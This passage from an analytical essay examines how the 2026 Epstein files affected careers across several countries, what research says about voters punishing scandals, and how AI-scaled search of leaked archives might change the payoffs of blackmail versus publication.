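The table covers people in public life. Most of the cases come from Axios' *Epstein files end business, political careers across globe* (2026) and Shapiro's *Epstein files fallout takes down elite figures in Europe* (2026). The Slovak and Swedish resignations come from Axios' *The powerful people who have been fired, ousted* (2026), and George Mitchell's comes from Deseret News (2026).

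| Country | Person | Conduct at issue | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Peter Mandelson, ambassador to Washington | Friendship, then alleged payments and leaks of government information | Dismissal in September 2025; departure from the House of Lords and arrest in February 2026; no charge by 22 June |
| Britain | Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor | Alleged sex with teenage girls, then alleged leaks | Loss of titles in 2025; arrest in February 2026 |
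| Britain | Morgan McSweeney, the prime minister's chief of staff | Advising Mandelson's appointment | Resignation |
| Britain | Keir Starmer, prime minister | Appointing Mandelson | Resignation in June 2026, for several reasons |
| Norway | Thorbjørn Jagland, former prime minister | Alleged corruption | Criminal charge |
| Norway | Mona Juul, ambassador to Jordan | Epstein's bequest of $10 million to her children | Resignation |
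| Norway | Crown Princess Mette-Marit | Holiday at an Epstein property | Apology |
| France | Jack Lang, former culture minister | Financial ties | Resignation from a cultural institute; tax investigation |
| Slovakia | Miroslav Lajčák, national security adviser | Ties to Epstein | Resignation |
| Sweden | Joanna Rubinstein, UN official | Ties to Epstein | Resignation |
| United States | Donald Trump, president | Past friendship | Still in office |
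| United States | Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Closer ties than he had described | Calls to resign; still in office in mid-February 2026 |
| United States | Pam Bondi, attorney general | Handling of the files | Dismissal in April 2026, partly for this reason |
| United States | Larry Summers, former Treasury secretary | Ties to Epstein | Withdrawal from teaching at Harvard |
| United States | George Mitchell, former senator | Ties to Epstein | Resignation as chairman of the Mitchell Institute |

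Mandelson, Jagland and Trump deny wrongdoing, and Andrew denies the sexual allegations. The House committee also reported that testimony confirmed Trump's "lack of involvement".

News organisations compiled these lists to show who had suffered, so the lists leave out most of those who did not, and the table cannot give the share of people who survived exposure. It does show a pattern in who lost their posts. Ambassadors, advisers and chairmen can lose their jobs as soon as one superior or a board loses patience, while a president with a fixed term is much safer. Richard Painter, once the chief ethics lawyer to President George W. Bush, told Shapiro that leaders in parliamentary systems are more vulnerable because their own party can remove them. He also thought Trump had less to fear because he could not run again.

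Americans in business fared worse than those in politics. Brad Karp resigned as chairman of the law firm Paul Weiss, and Kathryn Ruemmler announced that she would step down as Goldman Sachs's top lawyer. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had called his dealings with Epstein "very limited" but later told senators that he and his family had visited Epstein's island in 2012. Only the president can dismiss him, whereas clients can leave a law firm if its chairman embarrasses them.

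An appointed official's secret may therefore give a blackmailer little leverage if the official's boss, such as a president, doesn't care about it. The boss has much more leverage, because he or she could keep loyal officials after a scandal and dismiss disloyal ones for the same conduct.

### Whether the later revelations mattered less

Later revelations did more damage than earlier ones to the two best-known British figures, the opposite of what we would expect if mass exposure had made scandal normal. Mandelson's friendship with Epstein had been public knowledge for years when Starmer appointed him ambassador. He lost the post in September 2025 because of new emails, and the January files led to a criminal investigation. Andrew had already lost his titles when the documents about his work as a trade envoy led to his arrest.

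But the later allegations also differed in kind. Voters who had grown used to hearing about friendships with Epstein might still care about leaked government documents. A fair test would compare similar revelations at different times. Karp's case comes closest. His firm said that he had attended only two dinners with Epstein and had never seen or taken part in misconduct, but he still resigned on 4 February, when newspapers were already reporting many more serious cases.

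Most of the resignations came within three weeks of the January release. The New York Times began with a list of about 30 names, and other newsrooms also looked first for the people they expected to find. The best-known people and worst messages therefore probably came out early, which left less for later searches to find. For that reason, a later slowdown in resignations would not prove that people had grown tired of the story.

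The aftermath gives mixed evidence. In October British police accepted that a court had wrongly granted the warrants they used to search properties linked to Andrew (The News International, *Full text of police statement on Andrew Mountbatten-Windsor search warrants*, 2026). In November the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, dropped Starmer's plan for a law to take away Mandelson's peerage (Mansfield, *Plaid Cymru hits out as No 10 abandons plans to strip Mandelson*, 2026). Yet in the United States, candidates and their supporters ran more than 350 different advertisements mentioning Epstein in the last two months before the midterm elections, which suggests they thought voters still cared.

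The Epstein files are also an unusual mass exposure because every embarrassing message was connected to the same notorious man. Each disclosure reminded people of his crimes, which may have made even a dinner invitation look worse. If a group exposed 200 unrelated affairs, tax problems and addictions, the public might remember hardly any of them.

### What research on scandal has found

Britain had a scandal closer to that second kind in 2009, when The Daily Telegraph obtained the expense claims of the whole House of Commons and published them day after day. Some claims were comic, such as one that included the cost of clearing a moat, and others were criminal. *Electoral Accountability and the UK Parliamentary Expenses Scandal* (Eggers and Fisher, 2011) compared the results of implicated MPs with those of other MPs at the next election, and found that voters punished the implicated MPs by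 only about 1.5 percentage points.

*Scandals and Congressional Elections in the Post-Watergate Era* (Basinger, 2013) found that members of the US House involved in scandals lost about 5 per cent of the vote on average. The British figure is smaller, as one would expect if simultaneous scandals dilute one another's effect. But the two countries also have different party systems, and many of the expense claims were less serious than the typical American scandal. Many of the worst offenders in Britain stood down before the election, so voters could not punish them.

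A legislator can often survive losing even 5 points. One who expected 60 per cent of a two-party vote would still win with 55. For someone in a safe seat, the party's reaction may matter much more than the voters'.

There is better evidence that news stories compete for attention. Nyhan (2015), in *Scandal Potential*, found that accusations against US presidents grew into press scandals less often when other events crowded the news, and more often when the president was unpopular with the other party's supporters. A blackmailer's threat might therefore be weaker in a busy news week. Kumlin and Esaiasson (2012), in *Scandal Fatigue?*, found that elections marked by scandal became more common in Western Europe from 1977 to 2007, while their effect on people's satisfaction with democracy weakened. That is a kind of fatigue, but people may stop blaming democracy for scandals and still vote against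 the politician involved.

Partisanship protects politicians because a voter who dislikes a corrupt candidate may dislike the other party more. *Partisanship and Electoral Accountability* (Eggers, 2014) found that after the expenses scandal, voters punished implicated MPs less where more was at stake in the choice between the parties. *Do Scandals Matter?* (Rottinghaus, 2023) found signs in American scandals since the 1970s that politicians now survive them more easily, though not in every office.

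Survey experiments can easily exaggerate how much voters punish a scandal. *Corruption Information and Vote Share* (Incerti 2020) combined the results of many experiments that told people about a politician's corruption. The information lowered a candidate's vote share by about 32 percentage points in hypothetical contests, but the average effect was about zero when researchers informed real voters before real elections. Some of those voters may never have read the information, or may have known it already. But survey respondents also give up nothing by condemning an invented politician, while a real voter may have to help the other party win.

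The kind of misconduct matters too. Doherty, Dowling and Miller (2011), in *Are Financial or Moral Scandals Worse?*, asked Americans to judge an invented politician who had either evaded tax or had an affair. Tax evasion hurt their opinion of his job performance more, and abuse of power added to the damage. This fits events in Britain, where police arrested Andrew and Mandelson over alleged leaks of official information.

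### Calling a true report fake

A politician can also dismiss a true story as misinformation. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested this tactic in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals, and some then read an invented statement in which the politician made this false claim. The false denials won back support, even from people outside the politician's party, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing. They worked against written reports but mostly failed against video.

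The real effect may be smaller because these were survey experiments, and Incerti's comparison shows how misleading those can be. A real politician would also face reporters who kept producing evidence. But the difference between text and video matters for AI-scaled discovery, because a search of someone's mailbox mostly finds text. The experiments also predate today's best AI-generated video, so video may since have lost some of its advantage.

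The Epstein emails were harder to dismiss because the government had published them. Even so, an editor at the New York Times told the Reuters Institute that "absolute AI-generated fakes" were circulating alongside the real documents. An anonymous blackmailer has no official archive, but might still be able to prove that an email is real, because many mail services attach a digital signature that shows whether anyone has altered a message. A newspaper could check the signature, even if few voters would.

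### When others can search the same data

Before the release, someone who wanted a favour from Andrew might have been able to get it by threatening to reveal an email about him. That threat no longer worked once a law had opened the files to everyone, and a member of the public found the email within days.

Exclusivity can disappear long before a secret becomes public. The legislator in the starting case stops yielding once the chance *r* that somebody else will reveal the affair reaches one third. Suppose that *n* other groups hold the same data and that each independently has a chance *h* of publishing the secret. Then

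*r* = 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ.

If *h* is 10 per cent, three other groups raise *r* to about 27 per cent, and the legislator still yields. A fourth raises it to 34 per cent, and the legislator refuses. A single newspaper with an even chance of publishing would also be enough to make the legislator refuse. The outcome therefore depends on who else has the data as well as how many do, because reporters look for secrets to publish, while other blackmailers may keep them for their own use.

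AI raises *h* because a group no longer needs dozens of readers to find what is in an archive. A thief who shared an archive with a few others could once hope that nobody else would notice a particular email for years, but that hope is less reasonable when searching millions of pages costs less than a laptop. If only one group has copied a legislator's mailbox, however, better models don't give anyone else access to it.

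The lack of a scandal also doesn't show that there is nothing to find. The Department of Justice called some claims about Trump in the files false, and argued that his opponents would already have used them if they had any credibility. The claims may well be false, but this argument is weak because evidence can take years to surface. Andrew's alleged leaks took place in 2010, and the email that led to his arrest came to public attention only in 2026.

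### Publishing instead of threatening

Someone who wants power may do better by publishing a secret than by threatening to. If the aim is to remove an opponent, the opponent doesn't have to believe a promise, obey an order or keep quiet for years, so the last three of the six steps from secret to obedience are unnecessary. Journalists will also do much of the verification, and the BBC listener only had to send a tip.

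Suppose a faction values an opponent's removal at 100 and thinks that publication has a 30 per cent chance of achieving it. Publishing is then worth 30. An obedient opponent who stays in office might be worth more, say 150. If a threat has a 40 per cent chance of success, it is worth 60 before counting the danger. A 5 per cent chance that the target exposes the faction, at a loss of 1,000, reduces the threat's value by 50 to 10, which is less than the value of publishing.

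If the faction would lose only 200 from exposure, the threat is worth 50 and becomes the better choice. Blackmail therefore suits people who have little to fear from the police, as Montesinos had for years, while outsiders have more reason to publish. Publishing is also risky because investigators may trace a leak, but an anonymous source makes no demand that points to a motive.

Removing an opponent is also less useful than controlling one. A legislator who resigns from a safe seat will probably have a successor from the same party, and another Labour politician replaced Starmer. The effects are hard to predict too. Few members of the US Congress probably expected their vote to add to a British prime minister's troubles. OPB's *Andy Burnham becomes U.K. prime minister* (2026) lists the Mandelson appointment alongside Starmer's poor ratings and Labour's losses in local elections, so nobody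 can say how much the files contributed.

The research on voters suggests that publishing a secret would probably do little harm to an elected politician in a safe seat whose party stands by them. It could do much more harm to an ambassador, an adviser or a candidate whom the party can still replace. A faction could also wait until shortly before an election, when the target would have little time to answer, though the story might then have to compete with a lot of other news.

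Whoever controls an archive can also publish selectively. In February 2026 Painter questioned whether the Trump administration was releasing files that implicated Democrats while shielding Republicans. He offered this as a suspicion, and the House committee's criticism of the redactions does not establish a partisan motive. But any government that holds compromising material on both its allies and its opponents could mislead the public about which side had more to hide, even if every document it published were true.

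With AI, a group could cheaply search the mail of every member of the opposition and publish the worst messages without making any demands. This would not give the group control over any officials, but it might remove rivals to its own candidates. That is a serious danger to democratic politics, and the usual objections to blackmail do not apply to it.

### Secrets that lose or gain value

A blackmailer who saves a secret for later risks people no longer caring about it. In the starting case, the legislator yields only while exposure would do more than about 67 units of harm. If that harm started at 100 units and fell by a tenth each year as voters became more tolerant of affairs, the legislator would stop yielding after four years. A blackmailer who expects this has reason to use the secret soon or publish it.

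Attitudes can also harden. Karp wrote to Epstein in 2015 to thank him for an evening he would "never forget", and stayed in touch until 2019, according to Deseret News. Those messages would probably have been of little use to a blackmailer when he wrote them, but by 2026 they could end his chairmanship. AI makes it easy to search an old archive again whenever attitudes change, so a group might keep harmless-looking mail in case it becomes embarrassing.

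### Prosecutors and families

Even if voters stop caring, an official may fear prosecution or harm to their family. Suppose revealing an affair would cause the official 100 units of harm, 60 from voters' reactions and 40 from the effect on their family. If voters become indifferent, *L* falls to 40. Obeying would then reduce the expected loss by only 12, so the official would refuse to cast a vote that would do them 20 units of harm.

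Voter indifference would do less to protect an official who took a bribe, because the official would still fear prison. If voters account for 60 units of harm and the fear of prison for another 190, voter indifference would reduce *L* only from 250 to 190. Obeying would still reduce the expected loss by 57, so the official would yield. Scandal fatigue would therefore free people with embarrassing secrets from coercion before it freed people with criminal ones.

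Families may not get used to scandal at all. A husband who learns of his wife's affair will take little comfort in how many other politicians have had one. Fear of hurting their families could be enough to make some officials comply, especially if the blackmailer asks for something small.

The fear of prosecution depends on what prosecutors are likely to do. After the expenses scandal, several British politicians went to prison for false accounting, even though voters had punished most implicated MPs only lightly. Jagland could face up to ten years in prison if convicted. But Axios' *U.K. Prime Minister Keir Starmer resigns* (2026) reports that Mandelson had still not been charged when Starmer resigned, four months after Mandelson's arrest. An official who watched these cases might conclude that arrest was quite likely and conviction much less so, but the prospect of arrest alone would be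 enough to frighten many people in office.
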